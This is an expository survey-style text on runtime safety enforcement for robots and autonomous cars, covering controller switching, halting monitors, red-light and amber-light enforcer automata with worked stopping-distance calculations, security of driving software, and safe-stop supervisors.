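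*SOTER*, a programming framework for robots by Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, combines an advanced controller that nobody has verified, a slower safe controller with proven behaviour, and a decision module that chooses between them at regular intervals of length Δ. If the worst possible commands could take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ, the decision module switches to the safe controller. A look-ahead of only one interval could be too short, because the robot might already be out of the safe region by the next check.

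Many earlier Simplex systems could switch only from the advanced controller to the safe one. SOTER also switches back once the robot is deep enough inside the safe region to stay safe for another 2Δ, whatever the advanced controller does. For this to work, the safe controller must keep the robot in the safe region indefinitely and eventually bring it to that inner zone. The proof assumes nothing about the advanced controller except the range of commands it can issue, so it also covers controllers based on machine learning.

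A long interval Δ makes the safe controller take over far from any obstacle and keep control for longer, but a very short one can make the two controllers alternate too often.

In one test, a simulated drone flew a course between obstacles. The flight took 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone, which sometimes caused collisions; 24 seconds with the safe controller alone; and 14 seconds with SOTER switching between them. A separate module monitored the battery and landed the drone when the remaining charge might soon be too low for a safe landing.

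Desai and colleagues then simulated 104 hours of flight, about 1,500 kilometres, over a model city. The advanced controllers flew the drone more than 96% of the time. Safe controllers took over and averted a possible failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer didn't run the safe controller soon enough. Taken at face value, these figures mean about one needed takeover in four came too late.

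The crashes don't contradict the proof, which assumes that every component runs on schedule. The simulations used ordinary operating-system timers, and Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes. The result does show how much depends on the delay, t, in the stopping-distance formula. An enforcer with the right rule and response still fails if that delay is longer than its designers assumed. The test conditions were otherwise favourable, with no wind and fixed obstacles whose positions the software knew in advance.

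In a car, the trusted controller can be as simple as an emergency brake, as in Aniculaesei and Elhajji's selection layer. Full braking is much easier to verify than a second driving program, but it is a trustworthy fallback only if the car is safe where it stops.

### Machines that can simply halt

Halting does suit some machines. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system for robots that carry out spoken or written requests, such as bringing someone a cup of coffee. A language model turns the request into a sequence of separate actions. Before the robot starts, SafeGate decides whether to authorize the task, ask for more information or refuse. For an authorized task, it lists the conditions that must hold throughout, those that must hold before particular actions, and the dangers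 that should end the task.

A monitor checks the relevant conditions before and after each action and halts the robot at once if any is violated. The halt state is absorbing, so the monitor rejects every later action and the planner can't override it. This is essentially Schneider's halting monitor applied to a robot arm or a household robot. It works because the task has natural pauses between actions, when the robot can stand still and the monitor can block the next action before it begins.

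Even here, halting has limits. Some conditions must hold throughout, but the monitor checks them only after an action has finished, so it may detect a violation after it has happened and can then only prevent further ones. A robot that halts forever while holding a hot cup or standing in front of a doorway may also create a new hazard.

The published results include little evidence about how well SafeGate's halting monitor works. In a benchmark of 230 tasks, SafeGate authorized 77 of 83 safe tasks and none of 100 unsafe ones, but this tested only the decision made before the robot starts. SafeGate also blocked all 30 simulated hazardous tasks at that stage, so the monitor never had to act. Obi and colleagues ran the monitor on a real robot and reported that it was useful, but gave no figures. They leave repairing unsafe commands, instead of rejecting them, for future work.

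A car waiting at a red light is much like this robot. It is stationary, so its stopping distance is zero, and an enforcer can keep it there by blocking the command to move.

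## Stopping the car as the response to a broken rule, 2020

If a car is still driving towards a red light, the enforcer must first stop it. *Formal Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shankar, Ujwal V. R. and colleagues, 2020) made this stop the response to any broken rule. The six-page paper appeared in the proceedings of a September 2020 workshop on artificial intelligence and formal verification. According to a one-sentence summary by Sun and colleagues, an automaton defines the policy, and the enforcer makes the car stop when the car violates it.

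Two of the four authors, Srinivas Pinisetty and Partha Roop, had worked on the 2017 pacemaker enforcer, which corrects individual signals and never switches the device off. Stopping the car is much closer to what Schneider's halting monitor does. Sun and colleagues group it with emergency braking as "weak" enforcement.

The enforcer can brake after the car violates a policy, or early enough to prevent the violation. At 50 km/h, the car's stopping points in these two cases are more than 16 metres apart.

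### The red light, tick by tick

The three-state automaton for the red light illustrates the difference. The figures below are calculated, not measured on a test car. The light is red throughout, and a faulty planner keeps commanding 50 km/h. The enforcer runs once per control step of 0.03 seconds. At this speed the car travels 0.42 metres per step, and its brakes slow it at 6 m/s².

The late enforcer brakes when the automaton enters *Violation*. We assume in its favour that its brakes work instantly. The early enforcer has a delay of 0.3 seconds, but it also checks a guard, a condition that becomes true while there is still room to stop: "the light is red, and the distance to the line is no more than the stopping distance plus one tick's travel". At 50 km/h, the stopping distance is 20.2 metres and one tick's travel is 0.4 metres, and their unrounded sum is about 20.7 metres.

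| Tick | Time | Late enforcer, no delay | Early enforcer, 0.3 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 s | 21.0 m before the line, 50 km/h | 21.0 m before the line, 50 km/h |
| 1 | 0.03 s | 20.6 m before, 50 km/h | 20.6 m before, 50 km/h; guard true, enforcer commands braking |
| 11 | 0.33 s | 16.4 m before, 50 km/h | 16.4 m before, 50 km/h; brakes take hold |
| 51 | 1.53 s | 0.3 m past, 50 km/h; *Violation*, brakes take hold | 4.1 m before, 24 km/h |
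| 89 | 2.67 s | 12.2 m past, 25 km/h | 0.3 m before, standing |
| 129 | 3.87 s | 16.3 m past, standing | 0.3 m before, standing |

The late enforcer detects the violation within one tick and the car has perfect brakes, but the car still stops inside the junction, where crossing traffic has a green light.

It may also leave the car there for a long time. *Violation* is an absorbing state, so an enforcer that brakes whenever the automaton is in that state keeps braking until somebody resets the automaton. In Germany, that person could be the technical supervisor required by the 2021 law on driverless vehicles. Aniculaesei and Elhajji explain that this supervisor can stop a vehicle remotely or authorize a particular manoeuvre. With the early enforcer, the automaton never enters *Violation*. When the light turns green, the guard becomes false and the planner's commands pass through again.

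The automaton needs a fourth state, *Held*, to stop the car from jerking its way towards the line. Without it, the guard would become false at about 4 km/h while the light was still red, because the car's stopping distance shrinks as it slows. The enforcer would then release the brakes, the planner would speed the car up, and the guard would become true again. The automaton enters *Held* when the guard first becomes true and leaves it only when the light changes or the car passes the line. The enforcer brakes for as long as the automaton is in *Held*.

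The calculation also assumes that the car keeps a steady speed during the delay, and a faulty planner might be accelerating. *Safety enforcement for autonomous vehicles using Asmeta* describes an enforcer that allows for this. Its safety distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of safe driving by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which assumes that the car accelerates as hard as it can until the brakes respond. If the car can accelerate at 3 m/s², the stopping distance at 50 km/h grows from 20.2 to 22.5 metres. (For a car following another, the formula also subtracts the distance that the car in front would need to stop.)

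An enforcer that checks predictions has to look far enough ahead for the same reason. *Runtime Monitoring for Safe Automated Driving Systems* (Mehmed, 2020) estimates a "forecast horizon" so that emergency actions start in time after a monitor detects a failure. In its example, the horizon has to be at least 2.6 seconds, the time the car takes to stop after the brake command.

### The case for stopping

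The enforcer can brake the car without knowing how the planner works. It compares a few measurements with the rule and, when the rule is broken, sends the same command whatever the planner intended. The car's manufacturer can therefore replace the planner without rewriting the enforcer, as long as the measurements keep their meaning. *Serial Compositional Runtime Enforcement of Safety Timed Properties* (Shankar and Pinisetty, 2023) also treats the system as a black box when enforcing timed rules.

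Stopping also remains an option when the engineers' other assumptions have failed. The survey *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a system whose designers prove in advance, using a model of the surroundings, that a car always keeps a safe distance from other vehicles. While the car drives, a monitor checks whether the surroundings still fit the model. If another vehicle is closer than the model allows, the car enters a safe-stop mode. The proof no longer applies at that point, so the designers have little basis for choosing a more sophisticated manoeuvre.

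Stopping is available more often than most other responses. A lane change needs a gap in the next lane, and a handover needs a person who is paying attention. Brakes work in nearly every situation, though they are less effective on ice and riskier to use when another car follows closely. Sun and colleagues report that Apollo's stop command also takes priority over the planned trajectory, because the command prevents crashes in urgent situations.

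The enforcer can also stay small enough for engineers to check completely. Watanabe, Kang and colleagues (2018) turned to monitoring in *Runtime Monitoring for Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* because full verification doesn't scale to the software in modern cars. The red-light enforcer has only four states and three true-or-false inputs, which makes 4 × 2³ = 32 transitions. One person could check them all in an afternoon, but that would verify only the logic. The program that finds the traffic light in a camera image and reads its colour is far larger, and it usually includes a neural network that nobody can check this way.

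Another advantage of braking is that engineers can calculate where the car will stop from its speed, the delay and the road surface. To predict the result of a swerve, they would also need to know how much sideways force the tyres can bear and what is in the next lane. It is harder to predict what will happen to the car once it has stopped than where it will stop.

Enforcers that only brake are easy to combine. Shankar and Pinisetty studied enforcers connected in series, where each one edits the output of the one before. They showed that a chain of correct enforcers doesn't always enforce all of its rules, and identified conditions on the automata under which it does. Two enforcers whose only response is full braking can't give contradictory commands, and the car brakes if either requires it. Schneider's halting monitors have the same advantage, but in a car it is lost when a rule requires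 the car to keep moving.

### An emergency brake behind a neural network

These advantages matter most when the driving software contains no explicit rules. Grieser, Zhang and colleagues built such software for a model car in *Assuring the Safety of End-to-End Learning-Based Autonomous Driving through Runtime Monitoring* (2020). The car's lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and a neural network converts the resulting point cloud directly into a steering angle and a motor torque.

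Grieser and colleagues drove the car by remote control to record training data, and the network learned to imitate the driving. It learned safety rules only implicitly, from examples in which the driver followed them. Nobody can guarantee that it learned every necessary rule, or that it will apply them in a situation missing from the recordings.

An added runtime monitor with explicit rules selects a strategy for bringing the car into a safe state when it detects a violation. According to Sun and colleagues, the monitor checks the distance to obstacles along the car's current path and applies the emergency brakes if a collision is likely. Braking is an obvious choice because there is no planned trajectory to repair.

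Unlike the red-light rule, a distance check like this needs no memory. Whether an obstacle is too close depends only on the current measurements, so the automaton needs just one state besides *Violation*. The two kinds of rule also prevent different failures. With only the distance check, the car would drive through a red light at an empty junction, and with only the red-light automaton, it could hit a pedestrian who steps out while the light is green.

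Later projects in the same line of research extended the distance check. *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* (2023) describes a "safe zone", the area around the vehicle that must be free of obstacles. The monitor computes this zone from the vehicle's dynamics, speed and steering angle, then checks for lidar points inside it. The steering angle matters on a bend, where a zone running straight ahead would include parked cars the vehicle is about to steer past.

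*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) reports a test of this check on a one-eighth-scale model car. When a significant number of lidar points appeared inside the zone, the monitor triggered an emergency stop. A remote safety driver could see the zone and the points on a screen. The test demonstrates the mechanism, but a model car on a lab track has much less momentum than a full-size car in traffic.

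The designers of this monitor also planned for situations that no rule covers. A second component, the "quantitative monitor", flags driving situations unlike the known ones, but the delivery project didn't implement it. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) continues this work with monitoring for both faulty functions and anomalies.

### Which rules a stop can enforce

A car's run continues after the enforcer brakes, whereas a program's run ends when the operating system halts it. The automaton keeps reading symbols while the car slows down and after it stops, so Schneider's result that stopping early never breaks a safety property doesn't apply to cars.

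A stop can enforce a rule from a given state if the automaton never reaches *Violation* when the enforcer starts braking in that state and the car slows to a standstill and stays there. The red-light rule passes this test whenever the car still has its full stopping distance before the line, because a car standing behind the line does not break the rule.

Stopping also restores compliance with a speed limit, but it is out of proportion to the violation. A car doing 52 km/h where the limit is 50 can return to the limit in less than a tenth of a second by braking at 6 m/s². Continuing to a full stop takes another 2.3 seconds, does not improve compliance, and may cause a collision. A driver behind who needs one second to react and then brakes equally hard must be at least 14 metres back to avoid hitting the car.

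*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) allows milder reactions than stopping the car. It describes software that turns road rules into "must" and "should" directives for the program that controls the car. When the car's behaviour conflicts with a directive, a monitor can record the conflict, report it to an outside body or advise the control program. The car may depart from a "should" directive for a good reason. This distinction doesn't settle the speeding case, because a speed limit is a "must" however slightly the car exceeds it. An enforcer would also need to consider how serious the violation is.

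If the enforcer brakes only when a wheel touches a solid line between lanes, the car breaks the rule anyway and comes to rest across two lanes. Braking earlier helps less than it does at a red light. Suppose a car at 50 km/h drifts sideways at half a metre per second. It needs 20.2 metres to stop, and if its heading doesn't change, it moves another 0.73 metres sideways in that distance. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres of room on each side, so the enforcer would have to start an emergency stop when the car had drifted 12 centimetres from the middle. An enforcer that can only brake can't make the small steering correction that would keep the car in its lane.

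Stopping the car can itself break a rule. Under the Vienna Convention, as Aniculaesei and Elhajji summarize it, a driver with a green light may proceed unless the car can't clear the intersection before the next change of phase. An enforcer can apply this rule by holding the car behind the line, but if it stops the car inside the intersection, it breaks the rule. The late red-light enforcer does this when it stops the car there in response to a red-light violation.

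Mehdipour and colleagues treat not obstructing traffic as a rule of the road, and describe ways to rank rules by priority when a car can't satisfy all of them. Under such a ranking, an enforcer could let a car leave the junction even if this means tolerating a smaller violation. An enforcer that can only stop the car could follow the ranking only by not intervening.

The wording of a formal rule can also make stopping a violation. Chinese law permits right turns on red, but Sun and colleagues' formula can require them. If the light is red, the car is turning right within 2 metres of the stop line or the junction, and no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is within 20 metres, the car's speed must exceed 0.5 metres per second at some point in the next two seconds. A car that waits for green in these conditions therefore breaks the formula, even though the law allows it to wait. In Sun and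 colleagues' tests, Apollo also failed the traffic-light rules because it sometimes stopped before an intersection that it had room to pass safely.

Some rules also stay broken when the car stops. The same Chinese regulations require a vehicle driving in fog to have its fog lights and hazard lights on. Sun and colleagues' formula for this rule doesn't include speed, so an unlit car breaks it whether or not it is moving. Stopping an unlit car in fog would probably increase the danger.

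### Amber lights and the dilemma zone

Whether a car should stop at an amber light can depend on a few metres. Aniculaesei and Elhajji's monitor compares the car's distance to the stop line with the minimum safe stopping distance (X_C) and the greatest distance from which the car can clear the junction before amber ends (X₀).

If X₀ is greater than X_C, a car between the two distances can either stop or drive on, and is in the "option zone". If X₀ is smaller, a car between them can do neither. It is then in the "dilemma zone", too close to stop safely and too far away to clear the junction in time. The monitor has three rules:

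- If the light is red or amber and the distance to the line equals X_C, the car brakes progressively.
- If the light changes from green to amber while the car is in the dilemma zone, the car makes an emergency stop.
- If the light changes from green to amber while the car is no farther away than X₀, the car drives on.

Whether there is a dilemma zone depends on how hard the car can brake. A car 4.5 metres long travelling at 50 km/h covers 41.7 metres during a three-second amber phase. If the far side of the junction is 15 metres beyond the stop line, the car needs 19.5 of those metres to clear it, so X₀ is 22.2 metres. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds, X_C is 20.2 metres and there is no dilemma zone. If it brakes at 3 m/s² after the same delay, X_C is 36.3 metres and the dilemma zone is 14 metres long.

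Emergency braking in this zone makes sense if 3 m/s² is only the limit for comfortable braking. Suppose the light turns amber when the car is 25 metres from the line. Braking at 6 m/s² stops it almost 5 metres before the line. But if the road is wet and the car can't brake harder than 3 m/s², the same command stops it 11 metres past the line, in the junction. If it had kept driving, it would have crossed the line after 1.8 seconds, while the light was still amber, and cleared the junction 0.2 seconds after the light turned red.

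The Convention's exception for cars too close to stop safely would have allowed this. Aniculaesei and Elhajji sometimes describe a car in the dilemma zone as too close to stop comfortably, and sometimes as too close to stop safely. Their emergency stop works well if the car merely can't stop comfortably. If it can't stop safely, the emergency stop is stricter than the law and can leave the car in a worse place than driving on would.

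Their rules also show why an enforcer needs a record of its earlier decisions. With the harder braking, the option zone runs from 20.2 to 22.2 metres. If the light turns amber when the car is 21.5 metres away, the third rule requires it to drive on. About three ticks later the car is 20.2 metres away, the light is still amber, and the first rule requires it to brake. An automaton can prevent this reversal with a state for "committed to crossing", in which the first rule no longer applies.

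The printed code differs from the first rule in a way that may hide the problem. The formula has "red or amber", but the code tests for "red" or "red_yellow", apparently the combined phase that some countries show just before green. Aniculaesei and Elhajji translated their formulas by hand, and a mechanical translation into an automaton would have preserved the original condition.

Aniculaesei and Elhajji tested the monitor in a simulator, using an adapted manual driving system instead of autonomous driving software. In 100 runs on straight roads, the car approached a red light at 30, 50 or 70 km/h and never violated the traffic-light rules. The monitor reacted in 40 to 65 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels at most 0.9 metres. These are good results for red lights, but they don't report separately how the car behaved when the light turned amber inside the dilemma zone, which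 was the problem they set out to solve. In the one run they describe in detail, the car switched to emergency braking during the red phase, although their first rule requires progressive braking there.

The amber rules also depend on what the camera captures when the light changes. If a lorry hides the light at that moment, the monitor may apply neither rule. Aniculaesei and Elhajji assume that the system reliably detects the change and leave missed changes for future work.

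In a second experiment, they placed the car at 27 distances from the light, from 1 to 85 metres, with other traffic lights nearby. The system found the relevant light every time up to 76 metres, more than three times the stopping distance at 50 km/h on a dry road. It measured distance to within 0.4 metres. The early enforcer in the tick-by-tick example stops the car only 0.3 metres before the line, so an error of that size could put the car over it, and the guard would need a slightly larger margin.

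Close to the junction, the system had trouble telling which lights applied to the car. Between 20 and 25 metres away, it wrongly treated one or two other lights as relevant, and below 10 metres, three or four. At 50 km/h, the early enforcer decides at 20.7 metres, within the first of these ranges. If the light for a neighbouring lane is red while the car's own light is green, the enforcer may make a false stop, meaning that it stops a car that has broken no rule and is in no danger. The automaton would be working as designed, but the driver behind would have no reason to expect the car to brake hard at a green light.

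## Untrusted driving software and attackers who cause stops, 2017 to 2022

If a programming error makes the planner drive the car towards a red light, the enforcer could request a better plan. But if somebody has tampered with the planner, it may return another dangerous plan or none at all, and a car at 50 km/h travels another 14 metres towards the line with each second of waiting. A brake command from a separate component doesn't depend on the planner, so it works in both cases.

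Mistakes in driving software are common enough on their own to justify an outside check. In *A Systematic Framework to Identify Violations of Scenario-dependent Driving Rules*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2021) compared the code of Apollo and Autoware with 28 real driving rules about crosswalks, traffic lights, stop signs and intersections. They found 19 violations, seven of which created a severe risk of hitting pedestrians or blocking traffic.

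### Driving apps from outside developers

In *Towards Secure and Safe Appified Automated Vehicles* (2017), Jia, Zhao and colleagues considered what would happen if carmakers opened their cars to outside developers, as phone makers had done with app stores. An owner might install a cruise control app by an inexperienced programmer, or an app that disables a critical function during a journey until the owner pays a ransom.

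The AVGuard design starts with checks before an app is installed. The developer submits the source code and declares what the app controls, why, and in which conditions it is meant to work. An automatic analysis then looks for violations in the code, such as an entertainment app that sends steering commands or a driving app that doesn't react to red lights. Apps that pass this check drive a simulated car through traffic modelled on real recordings. The simulation concentrates on dangerous moments, which reduces the test mileage needed by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. The app store rejects any app whose estimated probability of a crash is too high.

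These checks can miss rare road situations and conflicts between apps, so AVGuard adds a watchdog, a privileged program on the car's operating system that intercepts the apps' commands. The watchdog senses the surroundings itself and runs a simple collision-avoidance algorithm. If an app is about to cause a collision, the watchdog makes an emergency stop or keeps the car in its lane, and ignores the app's further commands.

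One of the researchers' examples, an app that steers a car along a list of coordinates, shows why an app's own safety measures aren't enough. During a test, the car became unstable on a sharp turn and the driver had to take over. According to a comment in the code, the app stops the car if it strays too far from the path, but the command that follows sets the throttle to 100. If that means full throttle, as it appears to, the app accelerates the car when it should stop it.

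Jia and colleagues presented AVGuard as a design and planned to build it on a Lincoln test car. They gave no measurements of how many dangerous commands the watchdog would catch or how much delay it would add.

### Rules for the messages between modules

An attacker might also break into the driving software through a faulty program for a GPS receiver or lidar. In *AVGuardian* (2020), Hong, Kloosterman and colleagues looked for ways to limit the damage an attacker could do with full control of one module.

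They found that modules have more access to one another's messages than they need. A message can contain dozens of fields, and a module with permission to publish it can change all of them, including values it only has to copy from another message. In Apollo 5.0, which has 20 modules and about 400,000 lines of code, the publishing module only copied 61 of 203 fields, and the receiving module never used 520 of 749. The automatic analysis behind these counts produced no false alarms and missed three cases. In simulations, a compromised sensor program altered copied values so that the car misjudged an obstacle's position or stopped detecting it, and hit it.

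AVGuardian turns each finding into a policy that governs which module may read or change a value, not how the car may move. The messaging software blanks any field that the recipient doesn't need. For copied values, the module that first produces the value digitally signs it, and the final recipient checks the signature. If the check fails, the recipient requests the latest value directly from the source, and the car keeps driving.

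An attacker could also resend an old value with a valid signature, so the signature includes the time and the recipient discards values that are too old. In the hardest test, the resent values were only one message old. With the time limit set to catch 99% of them, the recipient also rejected up to 5.5% of genuine messages, depending on the message type. In a more realistic attack, only values at least four seconds old were useful to the attacker, and the system told them apart from genuine ones without error.

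The checks increased the average time between a position estimate and the resulting control command from 110 to 118 milliseconds, with a worst case of 138. At 50 km/h, the car travels 11 centimetres further during the average added delay and 39 centimetres further in the worst case.

AVGuardian can't protect the other 142 published fields this way, because modules have legitimate reasons to change them. A compromised planner could still publish a trajectory through a red light with every signature valid, and catching that requires a driving policy.

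### Replacing a module while the car moves

Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Guardauto*, instead tried to repair the compromised module. Guardauto divides Autoware into nine isolated partitions, so that a crash or an attack in one is less likely to spread. It gives each driving component a guard that monitors processor and memory use, which programs are running, and their requests to the operating system. The guard compares these with records from clean runs. Guardauto also compares traffic on the car's internal network with the commands that Autoware issued. When a guard finds an anomaly, it restarts the component or switches to a backup.

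A faulty component can make healthy ones look faulty by sending them bad data. Each guard therefore follows an automaton with the states *normal*, *pending* and *failed*. After detecting an anomaly in its component, the guard enters *pending* and waits while any component that sends data to that component reports a failure. It enters *failed* and repairs its own component only if the anomaly persists once the components sending the data are healthy.

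Cheng and colleagues tested Guardauto on recorded sensor data from road tests in Japan. They exhausted the memory available to the localization component, which estimates the car's position, and separately crashed the component that combines sensor data. Guardauto restored both components. It also identified the original fault in all five simulated combinations of failures. The tests were few, and Cheng and colleagues give no general detection rate or false alarm rate.

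Monitoring added little delay. The average transmission time of a localization message rose from 0.38 to 0.61 milliseconds. Recovery took much longer, as the distances calculated for a car at 50 km/h show:

| Recovery step | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Start one replacement program in a running partition | 0.64 s | 8.9 m |
| Recover from one failure and its effects on other components | 1.48 s | 20.6 m |
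| Recover from four simultaneous failures | 2.70 s | 37.5 m |
| Start a backup partition from scratch | 4.64 s | 64.4 m |

The two middle rows come from simulations that assume a backup is ready within 0.65 seconds. With the braking assumed for the red-light enforcer, the car could stop in 20.2 metres, less than a third of the distance it would cover while a backup partition started from scratch. Restarting a component can get the car driving again, but something else has to control it in the meantime.

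Guardauto spreads its guards across the system so that no single failure disables them all. *AVMaestro* (Zhang, Singapuram and colleagues, 2022) instead adds code throughout Apollo 6.0 to send information from every part of the driving system to one central module, where engineers can install their own checks and defences. The combined information made existing intrusion detectors more accurate, and the researchers describe the added delay as "almost negligible". Because AVMaestro is a framework for policies, the response to a violation depends on the defence that the engineers install.

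### What an enforcer has to trust

An enforcer designed for an untrusted planner still depends on other parts of the car. If it gets the light's colour and the distance to the line from the same perception module as the planner, one false value can mislead both. A distance check that used the altered data in Hong and colleagues' simulations would have missed the obstacle too. AVGuard's watchdog reduces this risk by sensing the surroundings itself, but separate sensing doesn't help if an attacker deceives the watchdog's sensors from outside.

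The data must also be recent. If a position message is half a second old, a car at 50 km/h is 7 metres closer to the stop line than the enforcer calculates. AVGuardian can check the age of a message because its modules normally run on one computer and share a clock. The enforcer needs guaranteed processor time and memory. Otherwise, an attack like the one on Guardauto's localization component could also delay the brake command.

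That command must then reach the brakes, and no other component may cancel or weaken it. A flood of messages on the car's internal network could block it, which is one reason to monitor that network. Another protection mechanism could limit how hard the car brakes. An enforcer that doesn't account for such a limit brakes too late, as it does when the road is wetter than it allows for. *Safe and Protected* describes a way for safety rules to account for such limits in advance, using less than 1% of the computer's processing capacity.

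All of these programs also need a trustworthy platform to run on. AVGuard's watchdog relies on the car's operating system, AVGuardian on the messaging software, and Guardauto on the host computer's kernel and the software that separates its virtual machines. That is a lot to assume. *Harness* (2025) identifies security risks in Google's Android Automotive system all the way from the touchscreen to the vehicle's network. *Embedded Policing and Policy Enforcement based Security* (2020) proposes putting checks in the layer through which the computer's components communicate, where the checks can work with different operating systems and contain a compromised component.

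### Attacks that exploit caution

Anyone who can make a rule appear broken can make the car stop, even if nobody can tamper with the enforcer.

Planners have a similar weakness. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) tested three planners from Apollo and Autoware by adding ordinary objects and road users to simulated scenes. For each driving situation, they defined conditions under which normal driving customs gave the car no reason to abandon its manoeuvre. A planner failed if it abandoned the manoeuvre under those conditions, but not if an object really blocked the road.

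The researchers found nine flaws, with at least one in each planner. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could cause an emergency stop, and one could make the car give up a lane change it needed to reach its destination. In one check outside the simulator, the researchers drove a real car by hand through a test scene in a car park and ran Autoware's planner on the recorded sensor data. The perception software detected the objects correctly, but the planner output a stop decision in every frame.

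Protecting the sensors and modules wouldn't prevent these stops, since every component was working with correct data. One of the nine flaws was probably a programming mistake, and the other eight came from overly cautious safety margins or assumptions about what other road users would do. Wan and colleagues warn that smaller margins could make the car less safe, and suggest margins that shrink at lower speeds. The early red-light enforcer already works this way because its braking threshold depends on the stopping distance, whereas a fixed threshold such as "no pedestrian within 20 metres" stays the same at every speed.

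Attackers can also make a car perceive obstacles that don't exist. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports tests on a real vehicle in fully autonomous mode, with a safety driver on board. In every successful attack, a false lidar detection triggered the vehicle's procedure for stopping at obstacles. The car braked suddenly or slowed before stopping, depending on when the false obstacle appeared. Such a stop could leave the car in a live traffic lane.

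An enforcer with an absorbing state is especially vulnerable to brief deceptions. One false reading of "red, past line" moves the red-light automaton to *Violation*, so an error lasting 0.03 seconds can keep the car stopped until somebody resets the automaton.

A simple defence is to require several consistent readings before braking. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) tested a rule that started emergency braking only if an obstacle was present for at least three consecutive frames. This reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%. An automaton can implement the rule with two extra states that count the frames. However, the rule also delays braking for real obstacles. If the lidar produces ten frames a second, waiting for the third frame takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. An attacker who can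 sustain the false obstacle for three or more frames can still trigger braking.

Stopping is sometimes the better response to an attack. Bello, Comert and colleagues (2026), in *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact*, simulated an attacker blocking the radio messages that automated cars use to learn the state of traffic lights. Cars that kept driving without the messages ran 68% more red lights than they did without the attack. When the cars instead made a controlled stop before the line, the increase was 12%, which was not statistically significant.

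The stopped cars wait until new messages arrive, so the attacker can probably delay them for as long as the attack lasts. Some cars would stop even without an attacker, because congestion on the radio channel also blocks messages. As the share of connected cars in the simulation rose from 10% to 90%, congestion alone reduced the proportion of messages delivered from 61% to 26%. The simulated cars had no other way to tell that a light was red. A camera that could read the light would make both the violations and the stops less likely.

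Detecting an attack does not settle what the car should do next. *AD²* (2026) presents a detector for attacks on camera images and suggests that the car could switch to a backup controller in a safe mode, but leaves this for future work. If the backup controller just stops the car, an attacker who wanted a stop has succeeded. AVGuardian avoids this by fetching the correct value and letting the car continue, which works because an unaltered copy exists elsewhere in the car. When the deception takes place outside the car, there may be no correct copy.

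## Choosing where to stop, and what stopped cars did in traffic, 2018 to 2026

A command to stop leaves open whether the car brakes hard or gently in its lane, or leaves the lane to park at the roadside. Each of these options puts different people at risk.

The hard stop from 50 km/h calculated earlier, at 6 m/s², takes 20 metres, and a following driver who reacts one second later needs a gap of 14 metres to avoid a collision. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² instead, it takes 52 metres and just over seven seconds to stop, but the same driver, who can still brake at 6 m/s², needs a gap of only 1.5 metres. Gentle braking is much safer for the traffic behind, as long as the road ahead is clear for 52 metres.

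A gentle stop also relies more on the steering than a hard stop does. On a bend with a radius of 300 metres, a car that can only roll straight ahead ends up 0.7 metres off its path after a hard stop and 4.6 metres off, more than the width of a lane, after a gentle one. A car whose steering has failed therefore has a reason to brake hard.

Either way, the car stops in a traffic lane. Pulling over avoids this, but the car has to steer, see what is beside it and find a free space, and it keeps moving for longer, perhaps with a fault. Sometimes the rule that triggers the stop makes pulling over impossible. For example, a car 21 metres from a red light has no time to look for a place to park.

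### A supervisor that tries the roadside first

*Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor* (Krook, Svensson and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that stops the car at the roadside if possible and brakes hard only as a fallback. The team came from the Swedish universities Chalmers and KTH and the company Zenuity. The program is a finite automaton, like the red-light policy, but it responds to failures inside the car and doesn't check traffic rules.

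The car's task is to drive from one car park to another. The supervisor's normal states are waiting for a goal, leaving the first car park, driving along the road, and entering the second car park. One planner handles the car parks, where the car may take any path that avoids obstacles, and another handles the road, where the car must follow a lane. The supervisor switches from one planner's path to the other's as the car crosses between car park and road.

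All the driving states sit inside one larger state, and the car switches from any of them to the safe-stop routine if GPS fails. It also switches if the planner can't find a path, because the car would otherwise get stuck at the boundary.

The safe-stop routine uses a method that Svensson and others published in 2018. Before the trip, a computer works out a library of stopping trajectories, from many starting speeds to many resting positions. When the supervisor requests a stop, the routine takes three steps:

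1. It selects the trajectories that fit the car's current speed.
2. It discards those that would hit something on a map of the obstacles around the car.
3. It gives each remaining trajectory a cost, based on where the car would come to rest and when, and picks the cheapest.

If no trajectory passes the second step, the supervisor makes the car brake as hard as possible. Krook and colleagues accept that this will probably leave the car in an active lane, but judge this safer than driving on with a critical failure.

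The automaton therefore has two stopped states for failures, *SafeStop* and *EmergencyStop*. The car's software cannot leave either state, so somebody has to repair the car and restart the software before the car can drive again.

### What the model checker proved

Krook and colleagues wrote seven requirements for the supervisor in linear temporal logic.

| Requirement | In words | Kind |
|---|---|---|
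| missionComplete | The car keeps reaching its goals, or ends up in one of the two stopped states for good | Liveness |
| stopInTheEnd | The car always comes to a standstill eventually | Liveness |
| allPathsKnown | If the car is at its goal, the planners have found every path it needed | Safety |
| driveOnlyOnPaths | The car never passes the end of one path unless the next is known | Safety |
| safeStop | A roadside stop happens only after an error, and only if the safe-stop routine succeeded | Safety |
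| unsafeStop | An emergency stop happens only after an error, and only if the safe-stop routine failed | Safety |
| failure | After an error, the car eventually makes one stop or the other | Liveness |

With F for "eventually" and G for "always", the first requirement is

GF *Goal* ∨ FG *SafeStop* ∨ FG *EmergencyStop*.

The order of the operators matters. GF *Goal* means the car reaches a goal again and again. FG *SafeStop* means that from some moment on, the car stays in *SafeStop*, which is how this notation expresses an absorbing state.

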